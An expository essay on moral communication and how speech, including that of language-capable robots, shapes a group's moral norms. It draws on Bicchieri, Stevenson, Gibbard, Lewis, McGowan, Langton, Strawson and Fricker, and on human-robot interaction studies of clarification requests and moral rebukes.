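# Moral communication and the shaping of shared norms, by people and by robots that speak

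## What moral communication and a moral ecosystem are

Moral communication is speech that applies, states, enforces or questions moral norms. People do this when they blame or praise someone, refuse a request on moral grounds, or give moral advice. Researchers in human-robot interaction study it because some robots now converse in ordinary language, and what a speaker treats as acceptable may change what listeners treat as acceptable. They use the term "moral ecosystem" for a group's shared, changeable norms and whatever sustains them.

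Suppose a student asks a classmate for help with cheating in an exam, and other students overhear. If the classmate goes along and asks which answers are missing, the others learn that at least two people treat cheating as acceptable, and they may guess that more do. If the classmate stays silent, the others learn less, since silence could mean disapproval, embarrassment or a wish to be left alone, but they have still seen a proposal to cheat go unpenalized. If the classmate objects, the others learn that at least one person holds to the rule and will say so to a friend's face. The wording of the objection may matter as well. Wen, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Norm-Based and Role-Based Strategies for Robot Communication of Role-Grounded Moral Norms*, contrast refusing because cheating is wrong with refusing because a good classmate should not help with it. The second refusal may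 leave the asker to work out what the violation is, which the first states directly.

None of these replies changes the school's written rules. What they can change is what the students expect of one another.

### Norms as expectations

The philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2006), in *The Grammar of Society*, builds social norms out of beliefs and preferences. Her formal definition, in the opening chapter, *The Rules We Live By*, concerns a rule R that applies to situations of type S in a population P. These are situations in which people's interests conflict but everyone could gain by cooperating. R is a social norm in P if a large enough part of P knows that R exists and applies to such situations, and prefers to follow it on condition that two expectations hold:

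- an empirical expectation, that enough others in P follow R;
- a normative expectation, that enough others in P expect one to follow R (and, for some people, that those others may also punish or reward one for it).

The condition distinguishes a norm from a habit. Brushing one's teeth is a habit because a person would continue even if everyone else stopped, regardless of what others expected. Someone who takes only an equal share of a cake because she thinks that others do, and that they think she should, is following a norm, since she would take more if she stopped believing this. A norm can therefore exist in a group that does not follow it, because people can have the conditional preference but believe that the condition is not met.

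Bicchieri uses the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect, to show how much a norm follower's choice depends on what she expects the other player to do. A selfish player does better by defecting whatever the other player does. A norm follower ranks joint cooperation first, then joint defection, then defecting against a cooperator, and cooperating with a defector last. If these outcomes have the illustrative values 3, 2, 1 and 0, and *p* is her estimate of the probability that the other player will cooperate, then cooperating is worth 3*p* to her and defecting is worth *p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 − *p*. She cooperates when 3*p* is greater than 2 − *p*, that is, when *p* is above one half. An overheard remark could plausibly raise her estimate from 0.45 to 0.55, which would switch her from defecting to cooperating without changing how she values the outcomes.

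For Bicchieri, moral norms differ from social norms because they demand, at least in principle, an unconditional commitment. A person has her own reasons for not killing someone she dislikes, and she would still have those reasons in a place where nobody else obeyed the rule. On this account, people's attitude towards a norm makes it social or moral, so Bicchieri classifies rules of justice and fairness as social, though many people would call them moral. She also has doubts about the distinction. In a footnote to *The Rules We Live By*, she imagines someone in a community where murder is a daily and accepted occurrence, who at first resists the violence, then reacts to it, and eventually commits it. She cites the testimony of concentration camp survivors and the recollections of SS officers as evidence of how fragile such principles can be.

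News about other people's conduct would not change a truly unconditional commitment. But much of everyday morality, including fairness and reciprocity, is conditional in Bicchieri's sense, so a speaker can influence it by changing beliefs about what others do and demand. A speaker can also change people's view of whether a norm applies. In Bicchieri's example, people who follow a norm of reciprocity may not apply it to a gift that was a bribe. This can happen even when someone's commitment is firm. For example, a student who would never cheat may come to think that sharing notes on a take-home exam is not cheating.

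Silence can also keep a norm in place. Bicchieri describes women who dislike wearing a veil but who each assume the others wear it out of religious conviction. Each secretly feels like a deviant, and nobody questions the norm aloud. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Candid talk would weaken such a norm, and the women might well be glad.

Researchers who study robots use "moral norm" more loosely than Bicchieri does, to mean any shared standard of right and wrong conduct that group members expect one another to follow. This looser sense suits the study of conversation because it leaves open how much people's commitment to a norm depends on what others do and say.

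### Forms of moral communication

Psychologists and philosophers have studied blame more closely than any other form of moral communication. *On the Perception of Moral Standing to Blame*, a psychological study, gives the common definition of blame as a speech act that morally condemns someone in order to call out a violation and thereby enforce the norm. A moral rebuke is blame addressed to the person responsible for a wrong, whether done or only proposed. Praise expresses approval of conduct that meets or exceeds a norm. In a refusal with moral reasons, the speaker turns down a request and cites a norm as the reason. In moral advice, the speaker applies a norm before anyone has acted.

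People also communicate morally when they respond to criticism. In *When Will People Regard Robots as Morally Competent Social Partners?*, Malle and Scheutz (2015) include in moral communication the justifications, excuses and apologies people use to negotiate blame. Listeners expect someone who broke a norm on purpose to give reasons that justify the act, and someone who broke it by accident to point to causes that excuse it.

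A clarification request, a question about which of several things a speaker meant, does not fit the definition neatly. Suppose the classmate answers the request to cheat by asking, "Do you mean the whole paper or only the last question?" The classmate has not applied, stated, enforced or questioned any norm, but bystanders may still draw a moral conclusion because the classmate has treated cheating as something to arrange. Robotics researchers have used the phrase "moral ecosystem" when discussing such replies.

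### From "moral ecosystem" to "moral ecology"

Williams, Jackson and Lockshin (2018), in *A Bayesian Analysis of Moral Norm Malleability during Clarification Dialogues*, warn in their abstract that the dialogue systems of current robots can harm "the human moral ecosystem". They do not define the phrase, and in the body of the paper they write instead of a system, network or framework of moral norms. Drawing on behavioural ethics, they argue that communities construct and maintain their norms, which all members have to follow, pass on and enforce. A member who reveals that he would break a norm therefore risks either being admonished by the others or weakening the norm, depending on his status. Williams and colleagues cite evidence that people treat robots as members of the group to some extent, and infer that a robot's words could have either outcome.

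A year later Jackson and Williams (2019), in *On Perceived Social and Moral Agency in Natural Language Capable Robots*, used "moral ecosystem" and "normative ecosystem" interchangeably and gave robots a more active part. They argue that people perceive talking robots as both social and moral agents, and that such agents help create, shape and enforce norms as well as being subject to them. They contrast talking robots, which can influence people on purpose, with self-driving cars, whose influence would be passive and incidental. For example, if every self-driving car kept the same distance from the vehicle in front, human drivers might start to do so too.

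Zhu, Williams and colleagues (2020), in *Blame-Laden Moral Rebukes and the Morally Competent Robot*, use the phrase "human moral ecosystem" once and "moral ecology" elsewhere, and the meaning changes with the term. They use "moral ecology" to mean a setting in which people develop virtues or vices. In a flourishing one, a robot's human teammates reflect on what they ask for and become better people. The idea comes from their reading of Confucian ethics. It goes beyond shared norms, because a group's norms could all stay intact while its members became more or less thoughtful about them.

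Wen and colleagues use both terms and make the most ambitious claim, that "moral communication is a method for building moral ecosystems". They think a well-designed robot should help to build the ecosystem, whereas the concern five years earlier was that a badly designed one might damage it. They also suggest that a robot could influence which acts people condone or sanction in others, with "ripple effects" beyond the people it talks to.

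None of these papers defines "moral ecosystem", but a definition that fits most of their uses is a group's norms together with the people, practices and technologies that create, maintain and change them.

The term "moral ecosystem" says more, in some respects, than "the norms of a group". It draws attention to how norms are maintained. On Bicchieri's account too, a norm would cease to exist if people lost the beliefs and desires that support it, so group members have to keep giving one another grounds for those beliefs. They need not intend the result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* entry compares norms to a grammar, which nobody designed and which arises from people's dealings with one another. The term also covers facts that a list of norms would leave out. Bicchieri asks her readers to imagine a culture in which the law forbids bribing officials and many individuals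 strongly condemn it, yet bribery is widespread and tolerated. It is easier to describe how law, private conviction and practice coexist in that culture than to say what "the norm" on bribery is.

The metaphor is vague mostly about things an experimenter would need to know. Bicchieri defines every norm relative to a population, whereas in the robotics papers the ecosystem may be a pair of teammates, a workplace or a whole society. The ripple effects are a conjecture, and Wen and colleagues themselves call them "potential". Describing an ecosystem as "healthy", "flourishing" or "harmonious" presupposes a standard that cannot come from ecology. In Bicchieri's example, the norm of veiling is stable even though most of those who live under it dislike it, and she remarks elsewhere that many norms do no social good and are difficult to remove once in place. It is a moral question whether a remark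 that weakened such a norm would damage the ecosystem or improve it. Jackson and Williams allow in a footnote that the desirability of any given norm may be a matter of opinion, and they leave the matter to moral philosophers.

### Moral competence and the two duties

If robots are to take part in moral communication, they need more than fluent speech. Malle and Scheutz, a psychologist and a computer scientist, set out to list the capacities that ordinary people expect of one another, without trying to settle what "true" moral competence is. They name five:

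1. *A system of norms.* People apply norms in highly specific contexts, update them constantly, and arrange them in a loose hierarchy, from rules (don't eat with your fingers) through principles (be polite to the elderly) to values such as respect.
2. *A moral vocabulary*, with which to represent norms and to blame, excuse or forgive.
3. *Moral cognition and affect*, the capacity to detect a violation and judge the person behind it. Told that Sharon left a shop with a T-shirt and did not pay, about three quarters of people judge that she did so intentionally. They should judge otherwise on hearing that she forgot to take it off in the fitting room.
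4. *Moral decision making and action*, which is ordinary choice under the constraint of norms.
5. *Moral communication.*

The number of components varies between papers. Wen and colleagues, citing the same two authors, list four and do not treat vocabulary as a separate component. More importantly, an agent can have some of these capacities without the others. A robot might reliably recognise theft but be unable to say anything apt about it. Malle and Scheutz also distinguish competence from moral agency, which involves disputes about consciousness and free will.

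Malle and Scheutz regard regulating one another's behaviour as the most important social function of morality, and communication as the means of doing it. They think silence carries risks too, because a community member who fails to criticise a wrong with appropriate intensity may be breaking a norm. A robot that assessed in a cold voice how much blame a man deserved for hitting a child could upset the person listening. However, they see an obstacle to robots criticising people, because people will regard robots as low in status, and those with low status are not always free to criticise.

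Wen and colleagues state the two duties that come out of this literature. Roboticists must ensure that robots do not accidentally condone immoral behaviour, and that they speak out against it once they detect it. In their abstract, they place this burden on the robots. Williams and colleagues illustrate a breach of the first duty with an invented exchange in which a person tells a robot to run over Tina and the robot asks which of two Tinas the person means. The robot's software might rule out running over anyone, but the question suggests that the robot would do it. Under the second duty, the robot should object, and Zhu and colleagues hold that it should be willing to do so even when that is impolite.

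The case for the duty not to condone rests mainly on the premise that a robot's words can weaken a norm worth keeping, which someone who thinks machines should not moralise could still accept. The duty to speak up also requires that a robot's words can strengthen a norm, that the robot can tell a real violation from an innocent request, and that people will tolerate hearing about violations from a machine. In practice the two duties are hard to separate, because a robot that silently carries on after someone proposes something wrong may appear to condone it.

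### Reading a Bayes factor and an effect size

Researchers test these premises by experiment, and several report Bayes factors. A Bayes factor is the probability of the observed data if one hypothesis is true, divided by their probability if a rival hypothesis is true. Usually the first hypothesis is that an effect exists and the second is that it does not. A reader multiplies the Bayes factor by the odds she gave the first hypothesis beforehand to get her new odds. With a Bayes factor of 6, someone who started at even odds ends at 6 to 1, a probability of about 86%. A sceptic who started at 1 to 10 ends at 6 to 10, or about 38%.

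Bayes factors between 1/3 and 3 are usually called inconclusive. Below 1/3, the data favour the rival hypothesis, so a Bayes factor, unlike an ordinary significance test, can be evidence that an effect is absent. Values above 100 are usually called "extreme evidence", and Williams and colleagues report 1069 for their hypothesis that a robot's question weakens people's own moral norms. The result depends partly on which effect sizes the analyst treated as likely in advance, especially in small samples, so Williams and colleagues repeated their calculation under different assumptions.

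A Bayes factor measures the strength of evidence, while the most common standardised measure of an effect's size is Cohen's *d*. It is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, which is the typical spread of individual scores. If one group rates an act at 4 on a seven-point scale, another rates it at 3, and the standard deviation is 2, then *d* is 0.5. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. With a *d* of 0.5 and bell-shaped scores, about 69% of the higher group score above the lower group's average. When the same people give ratings before and after an event, analysts sometimes divide by the spread of the individual changes instead, which gives a figure that is not directly comparable. A large Bayes factor with a small *d* means strong evidence for a weak effect. If the Bayes factor is near 1 but *d* is large, the study usually had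 too few participants to tell whether there is an effect.

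## How a moral statement can change what a group counts as permitted

Philosophers have offered two main explanations of how a remark could change what a group permits. One is that moral words express feelings of approval or disapproval, which hearers tend to pick up. The other is that hearers adjust what they take for granted so that the last remark makes sense, as they do in ordinary conversation. The two are compatible, but only the second can easily account for a speaker who uses no moral words, such as a robot that asks which of two people it should hit.

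### Moral words as influence

In *The Emotive Meaning of Ethical Terms* (1937), Stevenson argued that the major use of moral sentences is "not to indicate facts, but to create an influence". He rejected theories that took "good" to report somebody's desires or approval. On one such theory, "this is good" means roughly that most people approve of it, so a vote could settle a moral question. Suppose a woman tells a man that he oughtn't to steal. If he comes to believe that she and nearly everyone else disapprove of stealing, but does not disapprove of it himself, she will feel that she has failed to convince him.

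Words can have this influence because of what Stevenson called emotive meaning, a tendency to produce feelings in hearers, which a word acquires through the history of its use. This tendency does not depend on the speaker's purpose. In one of Stevenson's examples, a man refers to a woman of 59 as an "old maid". He means no harm, but she thinks he is encouraging the others present to feel contempt for her. "Elderly spinster" would have conveyed the same fact and made her less suspicious.

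Stevenson developed the theory in *Ethics and Language* (1944). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson*, the book treats a word's meaning as a pair of dispositions, one to evoke states of mind in hearers and one to express those of speakers. If a robot has no attitudes, its "that would be wrong" expresses none, but the words still tend to affect hearers. The robot might still be less persuasive than a person, since Stevenson thought that a speaker's open display of feeling helps to persuade.

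Stevenson also noticed that saying a moral sentence can make it true. In his example, a mother tells her children, "we all like to be neat". If she believed it, she would have no reason to say it. Telling the children that they like neatness leads them to like it, and "it's a good thing to be neat" would have much the same effect. Stevenson extended the idea to whole communities. When one person calls something good, a second comes to approve of it and repeats the judgment to a third. In this way, he wrote, "ethical judgments propagate themselves". He thought this explained why attitudes are more alike within a community than between distant ones. The explanation is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if neighbours had similar needs, and his 1944 book lists social needs and temperament alongside group pressure as sources of moral difference.

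The hearer can argue back. Stevenson compared moral argument to a couple deciding how to spend the evening, where one wants to go to the cinema and the other to the symphony. They may agree on every fact and still disagree, because each wants to change what the other wants. They give reasons (Garbo is at the Bijou, Toscanini is conducting), and a reason works if it changes what the other person wants. If they run out of relevant facts and still disagree, only non-rational persuasion remains.

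In 1944 Charles Stevenson offered "I approve of this; do so as well" as a working model of "this is good", though he saw problems with it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought the imperative was too blunt and implied a speaker who has authority over the audience and wants only to spread aims already settled. He thought moral talk more often seeks mutual understanding. Allan's *A Defence of Emotivism* gives a revised version of a softer formula, which uses "good" to express the speaker's approval and "invite-so-to-speak" the hearer's approval.

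### Working out norms in discussion

Stevenson pictured approval passing from one person to the next. Allan Gibbard's *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990) describes something closer to joint deliberation. In a critical notice of the book, Morris (1993) quotes Gibbard's claim that when people talk, they work out "how to live" and how to feel about things, as well as what to believe. In *Concepts of Concepts as Normative*, Gibbard (2009) recalls that the book treated normative statements as expressing a state of mind he called "accepting a system of norms".

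Gibbard distinguishes accepting a norm from having internalized one. Most people stand at a customary distance from someone they are talking to, though few could state the rule. They have internalized a norm, meaning that they are motivated to follow the pattern. Accepting a norm depends on language. People take positions in real or imagined discussions, which exposes them to demands for consistency. For example, an employee who says that it is unfair to take credit for a colleague's work can expect someone to say that she did the same in a report she presented last spring. She then has to withdraw the norm, find a difference between the cases, or admit that she did wrong. When many people are under this pressure at once, they have some reason to settle on norms that they can all state and live with.

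These norms also govern feelings. Gibbard (2007), in *Thinking How to Live with Each Other*, imagines a flash of resentment at someone who has taken the piece of cake he wanted. He may reason that the other person had as much right to it as he did, and the resentment may subside. If he complains instead, the others may correct him. Gibbard speculates that natural selection favoured people whose feelings respond to such talk, because resentment leads people to punish others, and acting on resentment that nobody else thinks warranted can harm them in the long run.

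On this view, to think an act morally wrong is roughly to think that other people should resent it and that the person who did it should feel guilty. A group therefore comes to count an act as permissible when its members stop thinking that anyone should resent it or feel guilty about it. This change of norm would show up in whom people get angry with and in whether the rest of the group takes their side.

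Both accounts deal with speakers who take a moral position. The classmate does not take one, at least not in words, when responding to a request for help with cheating by asking which answers are missing.

### Common ground and conversational score

The philosopher Robert Stalnaker defines the *common ground* of a conversation as what the participants accept for the purposes of the conversation and take one another to accept. People can accept something in this sense without believing it, for the sake of argument or out of politeness. Stalnaker calls what a speaker treats as part of the common ground a *presupposition*. *Philosophy of Language*, a lecture handout from MIT, stresses that on this approach presuppositions belong primarily to people, and only derivatively to sentences.

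Speakers often presuppose things that are not yet in the common ground. When a man tells a new colleague "I have to collect my daughter at four", he presupposes that he has a daughter rather than asserting it. The colleague did not know this, but she will normally just add it to what they both take for granted, a process called accommodation.

David Lewis generalized the idea in "Scorekeeping in a Language Game" (1979). He compared a conversation to a baseball game, since both have a score that determines which moves are correct, but he saw one large difference. A batter who walks to first base after three balls instead of the required four has broken the rules, and his walking does not change the count. In conversation, if a remark would be out of order under the current score, the score tends to change so that the remark is in order. Lewis added that this happens only within limits, and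 only if the other participants go along with it.

In one of his examples, a master controls a slave by controlling what the slave may do. At any time, a boundary separates permissible actions from the rest. If the master says that the slave must not enter the garden, which was permissible until then, the statement would be false unless the boundary moved. So the boundary moves inward and makes the statement true. When the master says that something is allowed, the boundary moves outward for the same reason.

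In "A Problem about Permission" Lewis treated the same game more formally. The *sphere of permissibility* is a set of possible worlds, or complete ways things might go. A command to do something is true if the slave does it in every permissible world still open to him. A permission to do it is true if he does it in at least one. A command changes the sphere from *S* to the intersection *S* ∩ *A*, where *A* is the set of worlds in which the slave obeys. There is no such rule for permissions. Suppose the master has ordered the slave to work all week and then gives him Friday off. The sphere has to grow to include worlds in which he does no work on Friday, but presumably not worlds in which he burns down the barn on Friday or takes Saturday off as well. Lewis looked for a rule that would add exactly the right worlds, but did not find a satisfactory one.

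A prohibition has fairly definite content, but hearers have to guess how far a permission extends. Someone who carelessly implies that an act is acceptable therefore has little control over which similar acts hearers will also consider permitted.

### Permissions that nobody meant to give

Lewis's master intends to change what is permissible and has the power to do it. Mary Kate McGowan argues that a speaker can change what is permissible without that intention or power. The philosopher J. L. Austin had called speech acts that grant or remove permissions, rights and powers *exercitives*, as when an employer announces that staff may no longer smoke in the office. In "Conversational Exercitives and the Force of Pornography" (2003), McGowan pointed out that ordinary remarks constantly do something similar. Once someone has brought up a particular dog, the others may call it "the dog", and using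 the phrase for a different dog without warning is a mistake. The first speaker changed what was permissible in the conversation, without authority and probably without noticing.

McGowan's *Just Words* (2019) extends this point from conversation to any activity governed by norms. Such an activity has general norms that apply every time, and each move creates more specific norms for that occasion. In chess, the rules stay the same throughout, but every move changes what the opponent may do next. A remark can be a move in more than one activity. When one man makes a degrading comment about a woman to another at work and the other joins in, they are having a conversation and also taking part in the way men and women treat each other in that workplace. On McGowan's account, the comment makes it permissible, there and then, to degrade women, even if neither man intends this or is aware of it.

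The analogy with chess is helpful but imperfect. Chess players know the general rules, so they can work out exactly what a move allows. A workplace's general norms are unwritten, and it is often unclear whether a sexist joke that met with silence made the next one permissible or merely more likely. McGowan's account requires that it made the next one permissible. If somebody objects to the second joke and the others treat the objector as the one who is out of line, the norm in that setting has plausibly changed.

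### Which Sean?

These ideas apply to an example in Jackson and Williams's *Language-Capable Robots may Inadvertently Weaken Human Moral Norms* (2019). A person says to a robot, "I'd like you to punch Sean." The robot asks whether the person would like it to punch Sean McColl or Sean Bailey. As with the question about the two Tinas, the robot's software might forbid the act itself. But dialogue systems of the time typically produced such questions as soon as they detected an ambiguity, before any moral reasoning took place.

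Let *P* be the set of acts that everyone present already took to be permissible for the robot, such as fetching tools and answering questions. Let *m* be the act of punching McColl and *b* the act of punching Bailey, neither of which is in *P*. The robot's question makes sense only if the robot would act on at least one of the possible answers, so hearers who accommodate it must add at least one of the two acts. They cannot tell which, so the new set could be *P* ∪ {*m*}, *P* ∪ {*b*} or *P* ∪ {*m*, *b*}. Now suppose that the person answers "Bailey" and the robot says that it will not punch Sean Bailey.

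| Point in the exchange | Sets of permissible acts that fit what the participants have said |
|---|---|
| Before the request | *P* |
| After the robot's question, if nobody objects | *P* with *m* added; *P* with *b* added; *P* with both added |
| After the robot refuses to punch Bailey | *P* with *m* added |

The refusal rules out every set that contains *b*, leaving only one, which contains *m*. So the refusal does not restore *P*. If anything, it makes matters worse for McColl, because the hearers previously knew only that one of the two men was an acceptable target, and now they can work out which. Jackson and Williams argue more cautiously that refusing to punch one specific person does not cancel the willingness to punch that the question implied. *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests* (2020) makes the same point about a robot that offers to punch one of two students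 and then refuses to punch Alice, which leaves it unclear whether the robot would punch Bob.

The derivation assumes that hearers only cross out possibilities and never reconsider. Real bystanders might decide that the robot had misunderstood and discard the implication. Whether they do should depend on how the robot words its refusal. "I won't punch Sean Bailey" is consistent with punching McColl being permitted, but "I don't hit people" contradicts all three sets in the middle row, so a hearer who believes it has to go back to *P*. The account therefore predicts that refusing on general grounds will undo more of the damage than refusing the particular act.

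The step from willingness to permissibility is one of two weaker steps. The question implies that the robot would punch someone, but people are sometimes willing to do what they know to be wrong. Hearers must also assume that this speaker does only what it believes is permissible. They may assume this more readily about a robot than about a person, because they think a manufacturer would not let its product offer to do something forbidden. Jackson and Williams, who studied a similar exchange about knocking over a computer, admit that they do not know what their viewers inferred. The viewers may have concluded that damaging important equipment was morally permissible, or only that the robot thought the computers unimportant, or that its creator had some good reason for letting it knock them over. Viewers who drew either of the last two conclusions would have changed their understanding of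 the situation but not of the norm.

The other step concerns what accommodation can do. *Philosophy of Language* notes that hearers might fill a gap with whatever a remark requires without giving up beliefs they already hold. The colleague who learns about the daughter had no opinion on the matter, but the people in the laboratory presumably had one about punching Sean. If accommodation only fills gaps, a careless question should do most harm where a norm doesn't cover the case or people are unsure how it applies, and least where everyone is already certain. The viewers of the computer exchange are some evidence against this limit, since they clearly regarded the act as impermissible beforehand and still moved towards accepting it. *Philosophy of Language* acknowledges, however, that the human's request could have had this effect without the robot's question.

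### Does the norm change, or only beliefs about it?

A sceptic could accept all of this and still say that the norm against hitting people has not changed, and that a few people have been led to a false belief about it.

The sceptic's objection has some force against conversational score, because what participants accept for the purposes of a conversation may lapse when it ends. Jackson and Williams themselves ask whether a robot's influence would end as soon as people left the room. A bystander can also find the robot's question funny and play along without believing that it is permissible to punch Sean.

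Social norms in Bicchieri's sense, though, are not fully separate from people's beliefs about them. If enough people change what they expect of one another, they will stop following such a norm, even if the change began with a misunderstanding. How many people are enough depends on the size of the group. An exchange between two members of a three-person team could change most of what the team members expect of one another, but the same exchange has no measurable effect on a country's norm against assault unless others repeat it.

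The mechanisms also differ in how easy their effects are to reverse. Suppose a student stops following a norm against cheating because she now believes that others cheat. She still prefers to be honest if others are, so evidence that they are should lead her to follow the norm again. If she has instead come to approve of cheating, in the way Stevenson describes, that evidence will not be enough, and someone would have to change her attitude again. Researchers cannot distinguish these two cases by asking only whether an act is permissible.

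### Whether the speaker needs authority

The person who said "I'd like you to punch Sean" could not grant permission to hit him, because no one in the laboratory has a master's authority over the norm against assault. This weakens the argument that this person moved the boundary, if anyone did, and that the robot's question merely shows that it detected the change. The argument, a philosophical version of the concession about the human's request, relies on Lewis's game, in which only the master can move the boundary, and on the robot being more like the slave because it takes instructions.

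It seems better to think of the person and the robot as peers. The person proposes something, the robot treats the proposal as acceptable, and a bystander sees that neither objects. The robot's acceptance is then a second vote for the proposal. How much it counts will depend on whether the bystander regards the robot as a member of the group.

Other philosophers give authority a role without requiring the speaker to have it in advance. In Gibbard's 1990 book, someone who makes a normative statement demands that hearers accept it, and so claims some authority to do so. If that claim rests on norms the speaker and hearers already share, the speaker needs no special rank. Rae Langton argues that hearers can accept a speaker's authority in the same way they accept that a speaker has a daughter when the speaker mentions one. If someone talks as if entitled to set the rules and nobody challenges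 it, the speaker gains some of that entitlement. McGowan denies that the kind of speech she studies requires authority, since a chess player needs none to change what the opponent may do.

These views fit different cases. Announcing a new rule seems to require the standing to do so, but a speaker can lower other people's expectations just by being taken as evidence of what goes on in the group. A robot could do that without anyone respecting it. A robot might therefore be better placed to weaken a norm by accident than to strengthen one on purpose, though this is an inference from the theories, which experiments could disprove.

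### Blocking

Lewis's rule applies only if the hearers let the remark pass. In his example of an objection, someone says that even George could win, and a hearer replies, "What do you mean, *even* George?" Langton, in "Blocking as Counter-Speech" (2018), builds a theory of resistance on such replies. The speaker has implied that George is an unlikely winner, and this idea will enter the common ground unless someone stops it. Answering only "No, he couldn't" disputes the prediction but leaves the insult unchallenged. To block the remark, a hearer makes the hidden assumption explicit and rejects it, which Langton thinks can make the speaker's act misfire, so that it never takes effect.

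In the laboratory, a bystander could say "Hang on, you'd hit either of them?" before the person has said which Sean they mean. If this objection works, the set of permissible acts never expands. The robot's later refusal is a poor substitute because by then the person has answered the question, and both participants have relied on the assumption behind it. McGowan has suggested that conversational score is generally easier to change than to change back, which would make early objections even more valuable. The robot could also have blocked the assumption instead of asking its question, since the original request already assumed that punching a colleague was something one might ask for.

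To block an assumption, however, the hearer has to notice it, which is hard because the speaker did not state it, and has to interrupt a conversation that may be about something else. If the hearer has little standing in the group, the others may ignore the objection. Objecting also draws everyone's attention to an idea that some of them might have missed. Hearers who stay silent therefore do not necessarily agree with what the speaker took for granted, even though, on Lewis's rule, their silence is often all it takes to change the score.

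### What a moral realist can accept

Moral realists hold that moral statements report facts that do not depend on what anyone says or feels. Stevenson expected them to object that people who ask whether something is good want to know a truth and be guided by it, not "mere influence". He replied that he did not understand what this truth was supposed to be about.

Gibbard explains the belief that one ought to do something as being like a plan to do it. One realist objection is that this gets the order of explanation backwards. People also believe that each of several acts would be okay, and no single plan corresponds to that belief. The realist therefore suggests that being okay may be a property that acts really have, and that "ought" means that one act is okay and omitting it is not. Gibbard replies that to believe an act is okay is to rule out preferring any alternative to it. Natural creatures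 can restrict their preferences in this way, whereas the realist still has to explain what "okay" and "ought" mean, and may need a strange non-natural property to do so.

A realist who rejects these replies can still keep most of the account of how talk affects groups. Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Some Problems for Gibbard's Norm-Expressivism*, treats the analysis of normative language as the claim that unifies Gibbard's book, but the account of discussion, consistency and shared feeling does not need that analysis, since disputes about facts also produce social pressure and convergence. Lewis's rule and McGowan's chess analogy are even easier for a realist to accept, because the permissions they describe hold within a conversation or a practice. A realist can say that punching Sean became permissible in that sense in the laboratory but was still just as wrong.

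Realists must deny that talk could make punching Sean right. They will describe the robot's question as misleading testimony, which may give people a false moral belief as well as a false belief about one another. They can add that their view explains why some changes of norm are improvements, since the members of the group have come closer to the truth. Stevenson would have to say something different, but he could still take sides. One of his examples is a munitions maker who calls war a good thing. Stevenson insisted that he was only describing how the man's words work, and added that he would be willing to join in condemning him on another occasion.

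## How blame and praise regulate conduct

Someone who joins in condemning the munitions maker accuses a particular man, as well as calling war bad, and usually expects an answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) counts beliefs, emotions and sanctions among the forms blame can take, and people can keep some of these to themselves. Many philosophers still think of blame as communication, because it seems to lose its point when its target cannot understand it. A driver may curse a car that won't start, but she can't make it understand that it has let her down.

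### Resentment and excuses

Most of this work starts from Strawson's 1962 essay *Freedom and Resentment* (reprinted in 2003). Philosophers were arguing about whether anyone deserves blame if earlier events determine everything people do. "Optimists" defended blame and punishment as socially useful, and "pessimists" replied that people deserve neither unless they have a freedom that determinism rules out. Strawson thought that both sides had overlooked the *reactive attitudes*, feelings such as resentment, gratitude, indignation and guilt with which people respond to the good or ill will that others show them. Someone whose hand is trodden on feels the same pain whether it was done by accident or on purpose, but has far more reason to resent it if it was done on purpose.

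An excuse, such as "she didn't see you" or "somebody pushed him", shows that the act expressed no ill will. Others can still blame that person on another occasion. With a young child or a severely deranged adult, people tend to suspend resentment. They take what Strawson called the *objective attitude* and treat the person as someone to manage, cure or train. The Open University's teaching notes on Strawson's essay also give addicts as an example, though many people do argue with addicts and blame them. Strawson thought that nobody could keep up this attitude towards everyone. He also thought that determinism gave no reason to try, since it does not imply that all wrongs are accidents or that everyone is deranged.

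### Act, charge, reply and repair

Russell (2017) describes McKenna's *Conversation and Responsibility* (2012) as building on Strawson's approach. McKenna compares holding someone responsible to taking part in a conversation. An action has a meaning, which depends on the quality of the will behind it. Other people reply to that meaning with resentment or indignation, and the person who acted can then apologise, justify the act or excuse it.

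*Minimalist Blame* (Fricker, 2025) takes an example from Jane Austen's *Emma* that contains most of these moves. At a picnic, Emma makes a joke at the expense of Miss Bates, an impoverished old friend. On McKenna's theory, the joke means something like "Miss Bates's feelings don't matter", because it shows how little Emma cared about them, even though she isn't trying to tell anyone that. The comparison with conversation is weakest here, because speakers normally know what they mean, while Emma has to learn it from somebody else.

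Mr Knightley blames Emma by asking how she could be so unfeeling to Miss Bates. Emma blushes and tries to laugh it off. She replies that nobody could have helped making the remark, that it wasn't so very bad, and that Miss Bates probably didn't understand it. Knightley answers that Miss Bates understood perfectly and has talked about it since. When Emma says that there is something ridiculous about Miss Bates, he agrees, but says he would let the ridicule pass only if Miss Bates were rich. She is poor and likely to become poorer, so Emma owes her compassion. Afterwards Emma asks herself how she could have been so cruel.

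It is less clear that the exchange repairs the norm for anyone else. Knightley warns Emma that some of the people present "would be entirely guided by your treatment of her". But in the novel he makes sure that nobody is near before he speaks, which probably makes the rebuke easier for Emma to accept but also means that those people never hear it. Emma's visit to Miss Bates the next morning helps to mend things between them, but a guest who took Emma's joke as permission to mock Miss Bates still has no reason to think otherwise.

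### Making the wrongdoer see the wrong

Fricker's *What's the Point of Blame?* (2014) describes a simpler case. Your neighbours promised to walk your dog while you were away, but didn't. You ask them how they could neglect him like that. According to Fricker, the point of saying this is to bring them to remorse, a pained recognition of the wrong they did, rather than to inform them or simply make them feel bad. If they are sorry only because you now refuse to water their plants, your blame has not achieved its point. If it succeeds, they come to see what happened more as you do, and to act on reasons closer to yours.

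The blamer may be the one who changes their mind. In another of her examples, a woman accuses a friend of disloyalty. He replies that he is entitled to his own opinions, and he may persuade her that she has made too much of it.

Blame can also affect people who do not yet see any reason to act differently. Fricker develops a suggestion by the philosopher Bernard Williams, who called blame a "proleptic mechanism", meaning that it anticipates the state it helps to produce. When you blame the neighbours, you treat them as if they already recognised that the dog's welfare should have mattered to them. If they want your respect, your reproach may bother them enough that they begin to recognise this.

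People often express blame to someone other than the wrongdoer. Two friends hear on the news that French lorry drivers may strike, and one blames the union while the other blames the management. Neither friend can influence either side, but each is trying to persuade the other, and in the process they test and reaffirm their shared standards. Manuel Vargas goes further and proposes gossip, rather than conversation with the wrongdoer, as the model for the whole practice of blame.

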